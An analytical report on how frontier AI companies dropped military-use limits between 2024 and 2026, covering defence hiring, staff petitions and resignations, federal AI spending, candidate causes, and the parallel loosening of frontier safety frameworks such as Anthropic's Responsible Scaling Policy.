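The best figures on defence hiring at the leading AI companies come from the research group Epoch AI. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) analysed the companies' openings in early March 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each had ten sales openings aimed at governments, including civilian agencies and American states. Only one of OpenAI's and two of Anthropic's specifically concerned national security. xAI had three government sales openings, two of them for governments outside the United States. Google DeepMind's adverts provide little information,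 because Google's existing sales staff sell its models.

Denain and Hutcheson also report that OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development made up 3% of its listings, which implies a total of about 700. Government sales therefore made up about 1.4% of openings, and national security sales about 0.14%. OpenAI had signed its classified agreement only days before, and one advert for national security sales is too few to show a trend. The count also leaves out engineers. OpenAI says staff with security clearances help run its classified service, so a search for every advert that requires a clearance might find many more jobs.

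A yearly series would need two kinds of measure. The first is the share of openings:

defence share = openings that mention defence work or a security clearance / all openings on the same date

The second measures people instead of adverts, with a separate rate for each direction:

inflow rate = people hired from the armed forces, defence ministries or arms makers in a year / average headcount

outflow rate = people who left for those employers in a year / average headcount

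*Pay and Beyond* (2025), a study of what employers offer for AI skills, uses a random sample of ten million American job adverts from 2018 to 2025. Such a sample would contain few adverts from any one AI company, so a data series on defence hiring would have to start from a list of employers instead. *Building a Custom Taxonomy of AI Skills and Tasks* (2026) reports that the National Labor Exchange has more than 173 million American postings from 2007 onwards. The researchers could not share that data, but they released 1.5 million adverts for federal government jobs from 2017 to 2023, which would show when the Pentagon itself began to advertise for AI skills.

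Keyword searches would produce false matches. Ascott (2026) reported in May that Anthropic was hiring a policy manager for "Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives" and OpenAI a researcher on biological and chemical risks. Both jobs exist to prevent misuse, but a search for "weapons" would count Anthropic's as defence work. Two people should therefore independently code a sample of the matches, as they would with policy clauses.

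One advert can also offer several jobs. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) found 748,690 jobs in 283,484 British civil service adverts. The 4% of adverts that each offered ten or more jobs accounted for almost half the total. The data exclude some security and intelligence posts, which the government fills through separate websites. AI companies may likewise recruit for classified work through personal contacts, without advertising.

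### What distorts a hiring series

The most obvious problem with counting hires is company growth. Suppose a company of 1,000 people hires 10 from defence in a year, and a few years later, with 5,000 people, hires 30. The number has tripled, but the inflow rate has fallen from 1% to 0.6%. Dividing by headcount solves this only if the headcount covers the right people. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* argues that the technical workforce building AI systems is smaller than people had thought, so a narrower definition would raise every rate calculated from it. Inflow and outflow also need different denominators. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) describes the US government's AI teams as typically small and overextended, while frontier companies employ hundreds of researchers on AI security. If five people left a government team of twenty for one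 of these companies, the team would lose a quarter of its staff, but the five would be a small share of the company's workforce.

Job titles can also change when the work does not. A company that sold to "the public sector" in 2023 may advertise the same work as "national security" in 2026 because that phrase now attracts applicants or customers. Coders should read the duties in each advert and ignore the title.

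Hiring also follows contracts. A company that agrees to run models on a classified network needs people with clearances whether or not its staff approve, so a rise in adverts for such jobs partly repeats the evidence from contracts. A better test of reluctance would be whether defence jobs take longer to fill or pay more than similar civilian ones, though higher pay could also reflect the scarcity of people with clearances.

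Resignations distort hiring data over time, as they do staff surveys. If half the people who object to military work leave and people with no objection replace them, the next staff letter will probably attract fewer signatures and the next defence job will probably attract more applicants.

### Protests over Israeli military contracts

The largest campaigns between Maven and 2026 concerned Israel. Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government and military under a contract called Project Nimbus. Workers at both companies formed No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign that called for an embargo on supplying AI to Israel's armed forces. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees after the campaign held sit-ins at its offices in New York and California, and campaigners later put the number dismissed at about 50. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who support such protests, write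 that a similar campaign at Microsoft helped force the company to reduce its ties with the Israeli military.

These workers mainly objected to a particular customer. Someone could want Google to stop serving Israel's army but not object to it serving the Dutch army, so the campaigns are weak evidence of a norm against military AI in general. The dismissals also make later petitions harder to interpret, since employees who agreed with a letter had more reason not to sign it.

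TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reports that nearly 200 people, about 5% of DeepMind's workforce, made a broader objection in a letter dated 16 May 2024, urging the company to end its contracts with military organisations. According to TIME, they wrote that "any involvement with military and weapon manufacturing" went against Google's AI principles. The signers read the 2018 principles as a broader promise than Google had made.

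Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025. That April the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of that decision and Google's Israeli contracts.

### The letters of 2026

When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, employees of rival companies supported it. More than 100 Google AI staff wrote to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits as Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, who organised a petition to Dean, puts the eventual number at about 250. He also describes persuading Dean to join staff from several companies in signing a court brief supporting Anthropic.

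The best-known letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urged Google and OpenAI to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight" (quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). The number of signatures depends heavily on the date. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 on 27 February. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* counted 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI a day later. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 on 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported nearly a thousand.

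In April, more than 600 Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to refuse classified AI work altogether. Google signed its agreement days later.

| Letter | Signatures | Demand | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, on Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | No "warfare technology" | Just under 5% of Google |
| DeepMind, May 2024 | Nearly 200 | End contracts with military organisations | About 5% of DeepMind |
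| "We Will Not Be Divided", 28 February 2026 | 573 at Google, 93 at OpenAI | Keep two limits | About 0.3% of Google; 2% to 3% of OpenAI if it had 3,000 to 5,000 staff |
| Google, April 2026 | More than 600 | Refuse classified work | About 0.3% of Google |

The fall from 5% to 0.3% at Google exaggerates the change, because Google had about 190,000 employees by 2026, more than twice as many as in 2018, and most of them do not work on AI. If all 573 signers had worked at DeepMind, which had about 4,000 staff in 2024, they would have been about 14% of its staff. The share of Google's AI staff who signed is somewhere between 0.3% and 14%, and calculating it would require knowing each signer's department. Google's staff have also protested in larger numbers, as in November 2018, when 20,000 employees and contractors joined a one-day walkout over sexual harassment, according to Belfield.

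The letter in support of Anthropic fits the narrowing reading, since its signers defended two limits and did not object to other military work. But Anthropic had already chosen those limits, and some signers may have wanted more. Google DeepMind staff did ask for more that spring. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI, and wanted Google to restore its 2018 weapons pledge. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a personal right to refuse work on moral grounds.

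The union said that 98% of its members who voted at DeepMind had backed the bid for recognition, which would cover about 1,000 London staff. Those voters had already joined a union that was campaigning on the issue, and Google pointed out that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted.

The protests had some effect on the Pentagon. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that some officials there were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven and its researchers had signed the brief for Anthropic. They feared it might back out again. Google signed anyway, but it stopped bidding for a drone contract, a decision Turner attributes to an internal ethics review.

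Outside the companies, people sometimes expressed support without acting on it. Turner describes a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris that February, at which nearly everyone raised a hand for a statement backing Anthropic's right to do business freely. The organisers had promised to poll members, but he says neither the poll nor the statement ever appeared. They gave him several reasons, including a lack of time. His account is one-sided, but it suggests that a show of hands should not be treated as a public commitment.

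### Who resigned, and why

Only a few people have publicly linked their departure to the Pentagon agreements.

| Person | Post | Departure in 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caitlin Kalinowski | Led hardware and robotics at OpenAI | March | OpenAI's Pentagon agreement |
| A Google director | Android platform security | June | The Pentagon contracts, and AI growth at the expense of climate goals |
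| Alex Turner | Research scientist, DeepMind | June | Google's classified agreement |
| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer, DeepMind | October | American and Israeli military contracts |

The entry for the director comes from WireByte's *Google Director Resigns Over Pentagon AI Contracts, Citing Moral Concerns* (2026). Liguori had worked on routing electricity more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced its classified agreement, using sick leave and holiday, but resigned only in October. A count that ended in the summer would have missed her. Biddle also distinguishes her from the AI researchers who resigned that autumn because they feared that AI might turn against humanity. A dataset that recorded only "resigned on ethical grounds" would not separate these motives.

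Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) relayed BBC interviews with several people who had left DeepMind or were about to leave over military work. Other outlets also covered the story, including EconoTimes, whose *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) focused on two researchers. Adding up the departures reported in each article would count the same people more than once.

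Jeff Dean is the hardest case to classify. He signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons and left Google in August 2026, after 27 years, to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific experiments (Ramesh, 2026, *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean leaves after 27 years*). Turner credited him with honouring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon. Google planned to invest in the new company (설, 2026, *구글 '전설' 제프 딘 떠나고 허사비스 바통 이어*), which makes it less likely that he left in protest.

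The same report mentions that two other leading researchers had left Google, Noam Shazeer for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic. A coder who guessed motives from destinations might classify Jumper's move as protest and Shazeer's as indifference, with no evidence for either. Because researchers often change employers, only stated reasons should count.

Turner thinks that pledge-signers whose company accepts such a contract have three honest choices: explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, say they no longer hold it, or quit. The usual defence of staying is that a senior person can do more good inside the company. Turner replies in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Google's agreement contained no binding concession to the objectors, so their influence had achieved nothing where it mattered most. He infers from this that Dean never threatened to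 leave. That doesn't follow, because Google could have signed despite such a threat.

### Testing the 31%

In the 2019 survey, 31% of machine learning researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation took on work they objected to. The Google employees who signed the April 2026 letter were in roughly that position, since they had objected in writing and the company went ahead. At the survey's rate, about 186 of the 600 signers would have resigned or threatened to. The public record contains three identifiable resignations at Google, plus the handful the BBC found. Even ten departures would be less than 2% of the signers, though still more than the 0.3% or so who left over Maven.

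The gap is too large to blame entirely on poor records, but it doesn't show that respondents in 2019 were insincere. A threat made privately to a manager leaves no public record, and Turner says several senior colleagues had signalled they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai. Some people leave without giving a reason. The survey also covered academics, for whom the question was more hypothetical, and by 2026 layoffs had made quitting a technology job riskier. Some of the most determined objectors may have left Google years earlier.

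Belfield's paper opens with advice from Demis Hassabis that AI researchers should "vote with their feet", because they were so scarce that companies could not ignore them. Turner came to doubt that numbers mattered most. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might give way if one or two people it could not replace were ready to leave. If he was right, even an accurate resignation rate would be a poor measure of the pressure staff could exert.

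## What caused the change

Turner's belief that one or two irreplaceable people could have stopped Google's deal implies that companies in general took on military work because their staff could no longer hold them back. There are at least seven other explanations, and all of them have to fit the same dates. Four companies loosened their policies within thirteen months: OpenAI dropped its military ban in January 2024, Anthropic wrote its exception for governments that June, Meta opened Llama to defence agencies in November, and Google deleted its weapons pledge in February 2025. These changes began nearly two years after Russia invaded Ukraine and ended almost a year before the Pentagon made "any lawful use" its general policy.

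| Candidate cause | When companies should relax their rules | Who should move first |
|---|---|---|
| War in Ukraine | From 2022 | European firms and makers of battlefield equipment |
| Rivalry with China | After events that sharpen it | Companies with most to lose to Chinese competitors |
| Military money and the cost of computing | When large contracts appear or costs outrun revenue | Companies short of cash |
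| Language models useful to armed forces | After ChatGPT's release in late 2022 | Developers of the best models |
| Imitation | Soon after the first company moves | The first mover's closest rivals |
| Weaker staff | After layoffs and dismissals | Companies whose staff had blocked contracts before |
| New US administration | After the election of November 2024 | Companies with most to gain or fear from the new president |
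| Direct government pressure | After an explicit demand | Companies that already supply the Pentagon |

### Ukraine and China

The war in Ukraine started too early to be the immediate trigger. OpenAI kept its ban for almost two years after the invasion, and Anthropic's 2023 policy barred battlefield management more than a year and a half after it. The war also mainly raised demand for things these companies don't make. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, traces the Pentagon's spending on cheap drones partly to Ukraine. OpenAI joined Anduril in a counter-drone project, but only after dropping its ban.

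Rivalry with China features much more in what the companies say. Clegg's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) supported Meta's case for American open models by predicting that a world standard would emerge with or without the United States. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "geopolitical realities" at an event recorded in Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024). He said OpenAI clearly sided with the United States and its allies but also wanted AI to benefit all of humanity, and had no settled way to balance the two. Asked about the trade-offs, he mentioned where to build data centres and which countries to serve.

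This rivalry already existed in 2018, when the Nature article used it against the Google protesters, and Google withdrew from Maven anyway. It can therefore explain the change only if it grew stronger. It did, but the timing fits Google better than OpenAI. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, fifteen months before OpenAI changed its policy. Efficient models from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused alarm in early 2025, a year after OpenAI's change but only weeks before Google's. In Asia Times that February, the engineering lecturer Zena Assaad wrote that there were "clear indications" that tension with China was influencing the companies' decisions.

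Meta had a more immediate prompt, the news that Chinese military researchers had built on Llama, and Gizmodo linked Meta's announcement to it. The news may explain the timing but probably not the decision, because Clegg could already name fourteen partners. Oracle was using Llama on aircraft maintenance documents and Scale AI was adapting it for planning operations, and such work takes longer to arrange than a reply to bad press. Meta also had a motive that no other company had, a dispute over whether Llama was open source. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Clegg's post used the term "open source" 13 times, shortly after the organisation that coined it had published a definition that excluded Llama.

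### How much money was on offer

Critics usually cite money first. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026), a review of Nick Srnicek's book *Silicon Empires*, says the prospect of lavish Pentagon funding was too tempting to refuse. The review also says all four companies opposed military use at the start of 2024, which overstates the positions of Google and Anthropic, since neither banned all military use. Quartz's *How Big Tech learned to love America's military* argues that training and running models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, that consumers' payments can't cover this, and that military work may therefore be "essential for survival".

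Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia support a similar case by citing a rise in the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts from $269 million to $4.323 billion between 2022 and 2023. The figures come from *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), which covers federal contracts whose descriptions contain "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Potential value is the most the government could pay if it used every contract to the full. The money the Pentagon had actually committed rose much less, from $190 million to $557 million, according to TIME.

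Most of the jump comes from two kinds of contract. In the later period, agencies awarded 226 contracts with a maximum of $15 million each and 25 with a maximum of $30 million:

226 × $15 million + 25 × $30 million = $4.14 billion

That is about nine-tenths of the $4.56 billion in potential value for the whole federal government. Agencies had not yet committed any money to these contracts. Larson and colleagues suspect that officials set them up at the highest value they had authority to sign for and left the spending until later.

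The two periods are not comparable either. Larson and colleagues describe them as the five years to August 2022 and the year after that. A later study by most of the same team (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, 2026) dates the first period from October 2016 to January 2022 and the second from then to September 2023. The second total probably includes the first, because it covers 657 Pentagon contracts although all the agencies together had awarded only 489 new ones.

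| Period, as dated in 2026 | Committed, all agencies | Potential value, all agencies | Potential value, Pentagon | Committed as a share of potential value, all agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | $269 million | 74% |
| To September 2023 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | $4.3 billion | 15% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | $90.7 billion | 8% |

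The fall in the last column means that the headline totals increasingly measure what officials might buy. In 2024 the researchers took the large new contracts as a sign that agencies were moving from experiments to implementation. Two years later, after another $87 billion in contracts, Denford and colleagues concluded that the government was still experimenting.

A search for the words "artificial intelligence" also misses a great deal of spending. Toh and Ayoub describe a 2022 contract, worth up to $9 billion, for Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon to provide the Pentagon's cloud computing. That is twice the 2023 total, so the total can't include it. Classified spending is missing too. Broader measures include too much. The Pentagon's request for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, for example, covers the drones as well as the AI in them. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending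 Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), by the market analysis firm GovWin, found $5.6 billion in federal commitments over those three years, with growth of just 6%. SCSP (2024), a technology policy group, says the money is hard to track because there is no standard reporting.

The $4.3 billion is weak evidence that money changed the companies' minds. It does show that Pentagon offices were preparing to buy AI before OpenAI altered its policy, so the timing is consistent with money being a cause. But the top new supplier was Palantir, and the other large firms entering the market were consultancies and arms makers such as Accenture and Lockheed Martin.

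The order in which the companies changed their policies better fits the argument that computing costs drove the change. OpenAI and Anthropic, which depended on investors, went before Meta and Google, which had advertising income. But the agreements of July 2025 were modest, worth at most $200 million to each company, and came eighteen months after OpenAI's change. If money drove the early changes, it was the hope of larger contracts later. Anthropic also turned away Chinese-linked revenue and later risked its Pentagon business over two limits, which suggests that it did not need military money to survive.

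Investors became keener on defence too. González's *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* counts venture capital firms among the main beneficiaries of the Pentagon's interest in AI. But the start-up investor Y Combinator turned towards defence only in August 2024, according to Fang's *Silicon Valley Goes To War*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already done so by then.

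### Models that armed forces could use

Before ChatGPT, a language-model company that banned military use lost almost no business, because armed forces had little use for its product. Toh and Ayoub credit ChatGPT's debut with spurring the government to adopt such models. The Pentagon was interested during 2023 but not yet convinced. In November, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said most available systems "aren't yet technically mature enough" to meet the department's ethical principles, The Intercept reported. OpenAI rewrote its policy two months later.

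This explanation fits the dates best, because it accounts for both the bans and their removal. It also explains why OpenAI, which had the best-known model, went first. Its spokesperson told Army Technology in January 2024 that the company was "already working with DARPA" on cybersecurity tools, so the work had apparently begun before OpenAI changed the policy text that restricted it.

Google gives a similar reason. *Responsible AI*, the post that announced its new principles, describes AI as "a general-purpose technology" that is becoming as pervasive as mobile phones. Google (2026) attributes the change to a "platform shift". OpenAI says in its 2026 principles that its approach evolved with AI capabilities, safeguards and "the global threat environment".

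AI's military usefulness can't fully explain the change, because Google's image recognition was useful to the Pentagon in 2018 and the company still let the contract lapse. Whether a company sells a useful product to an army also depends on what it expects to gain and who might object.

### Imitation

OpenAI's move towards military work gave its rivals more reason to follow. The first company to serve the military attracts most of the criticism, and a company that still refuses after its rivals have agreed gives up business without denying the military much. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, followed within five months, which is consistent with the companies imitating each other. By late November 2024, according to Fortune (2024), American defence agencies were testing models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral.

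The companies' wording is more direct evidence. In October 2024 OpenAI (2024) wrote that "democracies should continue to take the lead in AI development", guided by "freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". Four months later Google wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by "freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". The two companies are unlikely to have arrived at these justifications independently. Google may have had OpenAI's statement in mind, or both companies may have borrowed from the same political vocabulary. A common source is quite possible, because OpenAI published its statement on the day the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI.

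A shared justification doesn't prove that one company's decision caused another's. Google could have decided for its own reasons and then looked for a respectable justification. Imitation also can't explain why the first company changed. It matters more in 2026, when Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that three other laboratories were negotiating their own terms while the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, so each could see the consequences of refusing.

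### Staff, presidents and direct pressure

The decline in employees' bargaining power explains Google's change, the last of the four, better than OpenAI's, which came first. Google's staff had forced a retreat in 2018, and the company dropped its pledge ten months after dismissing the Nimbus protesters. OpenAI had no comparable history of staff blocking a military contract. The campaign at Microsoft and OpenAI's long deliberation over GenAI.mil suggest that employees still had some influence.

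The change of administration came too late to have caused three of the four companies' policy changes. Meta announced its change the day before the 2024 election, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made theirs months earlier. Google updated its principles weeks after Sundar Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration, as Fortune (2025) noted. But the Biden administration had also encouraged military use. Assaad points out that its officials met AI executives in September 2024 and that its October memorandum dealt partly with harnessing AI for national security, after which companies "quickly heeded the message". The timing fits Meta's change, but not OpenAI's deletion or Anthropic's exception clause, which came before those meetings.

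Companies that lobby for faster military adoption of AI also help create the demand that supposedly drew them into defence work. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) tracked nine AI firms that had recently won awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a winner. Their spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. In the last fiscal year, the Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion for them, which is under 1% of its budget.

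Officials put direct pressure on companies in 2025 and 2026. The Pentagon openly threatened Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that officials threatened any company over its published policy in 2024. Pressure can therefore explain why most companies went from a few named limits to allowing any lawful use, but not why they had earlier given up broader restrictions. Pressure did not always work, since Anthropic refused despite an explicit threat.

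### Stated reasons and suspected ones

| Company and date | Reason the company gave | What others suspected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Clearer rules, and room for work with DARPA | Pentagon interest, and the company's ties to Microsoft |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | The needs, missions and legal authorities of governments | Pentagon money |
| Meta, November 2024 | American open models should become the world standard | Embarrassment over Chinese military use, and the quarrel over "open source" |
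| Google, February 2025 | Global competition, and AI's spread into everyday life | Rivalry with China, and the new president |

None of the four announcements mentions the company's own revenue, which is a conspicuous omission. The critics' case has a weakness too, because they mostly infer motives from timing and several things happened at once. The two columns are also compatible, since an executive can sincerely want democracies to lead in AI and also want the contract.

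The change most likely happened in two stages. From 2023, language models became good enough for armed forces to want them, and companies met their first serious military customer. Keeping their bans now meant giving up revenue, which mattered most to companies with large computing bills. Executives could publicly cite rivalry with China as a reason to drop the bans, and each company's move made the next one easier. From late 2025, the government pushed companies to drop the remaining limits. On this account, the war in Ukraine is mostly background, and the new administration matters mainly for Google's decision to drop its pledge and for the second stage.

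### Companies without a ban, and companies abroad

Microsoft and Amazon faced the same war, foreign rival and Pentagon budget as the AI companies that rewrote their policies, but had no ban to remove. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented reality headsets, which it later reassigned to Anduril because Microsoft had not produced an effective prototype. Palantir's defence revenue grew by a median of 54% a year from 2016 to 2025, according to Toh and Ayoub. Demand for military software was rising long before 2024, so demand in general can't explain why the AI companies rewrote their policies when they did, though demand for language models in particular still can.

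Google joined the $9 billion military cloud contract in 2022, while its weapons pledge was still in force, so a wish for large military contracts doesn't fully explain why it later removed the pledge. It may have wanted work closer to weapons, or to avoid arguments with staff who read the pledge as a promise to stay out of all military work.

These companies also give reason to doubt that Silicon Valley had kept its distance out of principle. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists acknowledges that the Iraq war and Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about government surveillance deepened distrust. But it argues that founders in the 2000s were making too much money from consumers and businesses to seek Pentagon work. That explanation favours the thin-norm reading, as does Bowne's survey, in which most of the AI firms already found the Pentagon an attractive customer.

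Foreign companies would be a better test, because American politics affects them less. If the war in Ukraine were the main cause, European developers should have relaxed their rules before American developers did. Helsing, the German maker of AI-enabled drones, doesn't help test this because it sells weapons and so has no ban on them to relax. Mistral, which makes general-purpose models, is a more promising case. Klyman's April 2024 survey lists it as barring weapons-related content, and American defence agencies were testing its models by that November. A dated history of Mistral's policy would show whether it followed the American developers or changed independently.

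Even Mistral is not isolated from the others, since it competes and shares a customer with them. Klyman's study includes ten other developers outside the United States, and a repeat of the study could use them as a comparison group. European rearmament would complicate the comparison. Most NATO members have agreed to raise military spending to 5% of GDP by 2035, so a late change in Europe could be a response to local budgets as easily as to the American example.

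### Why four companies cannot give a clean answer

There are eight candidate causes and four dated changes, so some causes are likely to fit by luck. Suppose each cause predicted only which two of the four companies would move first. There are six possible pairs, so a cause with no real influence would still be right one time in six. Among eight such causes, an average of 8 × 1/6, or about 1.3, would match by chance. The two companies most dependent on investors did move first, but a match like this could easily be luck, so it is only mild support for the cost explanation.

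The companies also influenced one another, which violates an assumption researchers make when they estimate an effect by comparing cases exposed to a cause with cases that weren't. They assume that what happens in one case doesn't affect the others. If better models led OpenAI to change and OpenAI's example led the rest to change, the four cases provide only one independent test of whether better models matter. Adding more companies wouldn't help much if OpenAI influenced them too. Researchers also couldn't separate the effect of DeepSeek on Google from that of the inauguration, because both came within weeks of Google's decision.

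Internal records would help more than more public dates, since a company may decide months before it publishes. The most valuable would be commented policy drafts, the date of the first serious request from a defence customer, sales forecasts, and board minutes. If OpenAI's staff began to redraft only after a request from the Pentagon, demand would be the better explanation. Drafts at Anthropic or Google that cited a competitor's policy would be strong evidence of imitation. Notes on how employees might react would test the bargaining explanation, especially if executives had delayed a change until they thought staff would accept it. Some of the government's correspondence with the companies may be obtainable under public access law, as the 2025 contracts were.

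The "any lawful use" order also created something close to a natural experiment. Officials could not renegotiate every AI contract at once, so some suppliers would have faced the demand weeks or months before others. If companies dropped their limits soon after their own contract came up, direct pressure was probably the cause. If they dropped them at the same time, regardless of where their negotiations stood, imitation or a shared event is more likely. The comparison works only if officials didn't start with the suppliers they expected to agree, and researchers would need the Pentagon to release the dates of its negotiations.

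## Does the military case predict the fate of other red lines?

If companies gave up limits on military use once a serious customer made them expensive to keep, they may give up other promises too. The most important of these are in frontier safety frameworks, in which a company describes how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic risks and what protections it will adopt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with such a framework. The frameworks are a useful comparison with the military limits because the same executives face the same competitors in both cases, but the Pentagon has not demanded changes to the frameworks.

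### Safety promises that loosened

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter protections in place before going further. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

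Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped the implied promise to pause. It now keeps two lists, one of measures it will take whatever its rivals do and one of measures it recommends to the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research group GovAI, that protection against model theft by states moved from the company's own commitments to the recommendations.

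Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for giving up the promise. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Companies that take military work can similarly argue that refusing achieves little if rivals don't refuse too. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the promise before keeping it required any sacrifice, whereas Google and OpenAI gave up military limits when they had customers in prospect.

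It is probably a coincidence that the new policy has the same date as Hegseth's ultimatum to Amodei. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* show that the company had set one of the policy's goals by 19 February, and a complete rewrite takes longer than a week.

Anthropic's change to its rules on automated AI research is harder to defend, because it raised the threshold just as its models were reaching it. The old policy had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that its latest model had not crossed the threshold but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the rewritten policy removed the threshold. Under the July 2026 version,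 the threshold is met only if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic did not drop the subject, however. It had meanwhile promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its newer models, and it published one that month.

In April 2025, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the conditions it set, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to make testing for disinformation voluntary.

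The evidence is weaker at Google. In February 2025, the month Google dropped its weapons pledge, Google DeepMind (2025) described the security levels in its framework as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI" should apply. Google was presenting its own safeguards as advice to the whole field, as Anthropic did a year later, but this does not show that Google lowered any of them.

The pattern is therefore one clear loosening, one permission to loosen and one ambiguous phrase. Even Anthropic's promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund found that a footnote had always let the company relax its protections, at first only in an "extreme emergency" and from the second version whenever a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The thin-norm reading applies here too, since few people can have relied on the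 promise as firmly as its wording suggested.

### Drift or learning?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) ask how an outsider could tell a company that is becoming careless from one that is learning from experience. The question comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the erosion looked more acceptable, until those who wanted to stop a launch had to prove it was unsafe. Seven astronauts died when *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. Vaughan used the term *normalisation of deviance* for the process by which people, without necessarily acting in bad faith, break a safety rule, see no harm result, and come to treat the breach as normal.

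Barkett and colleagues find four conditions for this kind of drift in AI companies. Competition makes safety work look like delay, and releases without incident are taken as proof of safety. Divisions within a company keep warnings from the people who decide, and the companies largely write and check their own rules. The paper's weakness, which they acknowledge, is that complete evidence of drift emerges only after a disaster. Until then, departures of safety staff and revisions of safety policies could reflect learning just as well as drift.

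They propose a test that can be run without waiting for a disaster. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new safety information. If they are drifting, revisions should follow competitive events, procedures should become more permissive, and allowances for rivals should become more entrenched. Anthropic's changelog, the longest public record of this kind, allows a rough trial.

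| Version | What became looser | What became stricter | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessments every six months instead of three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Rushed tests were worse tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels |
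| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Nothing | Insider theft adds little risk at this level |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause promise dropped | Regular public risk reports | Rivals, politics and unclear tests |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | The trust that oversees the company can demand outside review | None in the changelog |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Only some staff must see complete risk reports | Anthropic must disclose its redactions | Sensitive information in a growing company |

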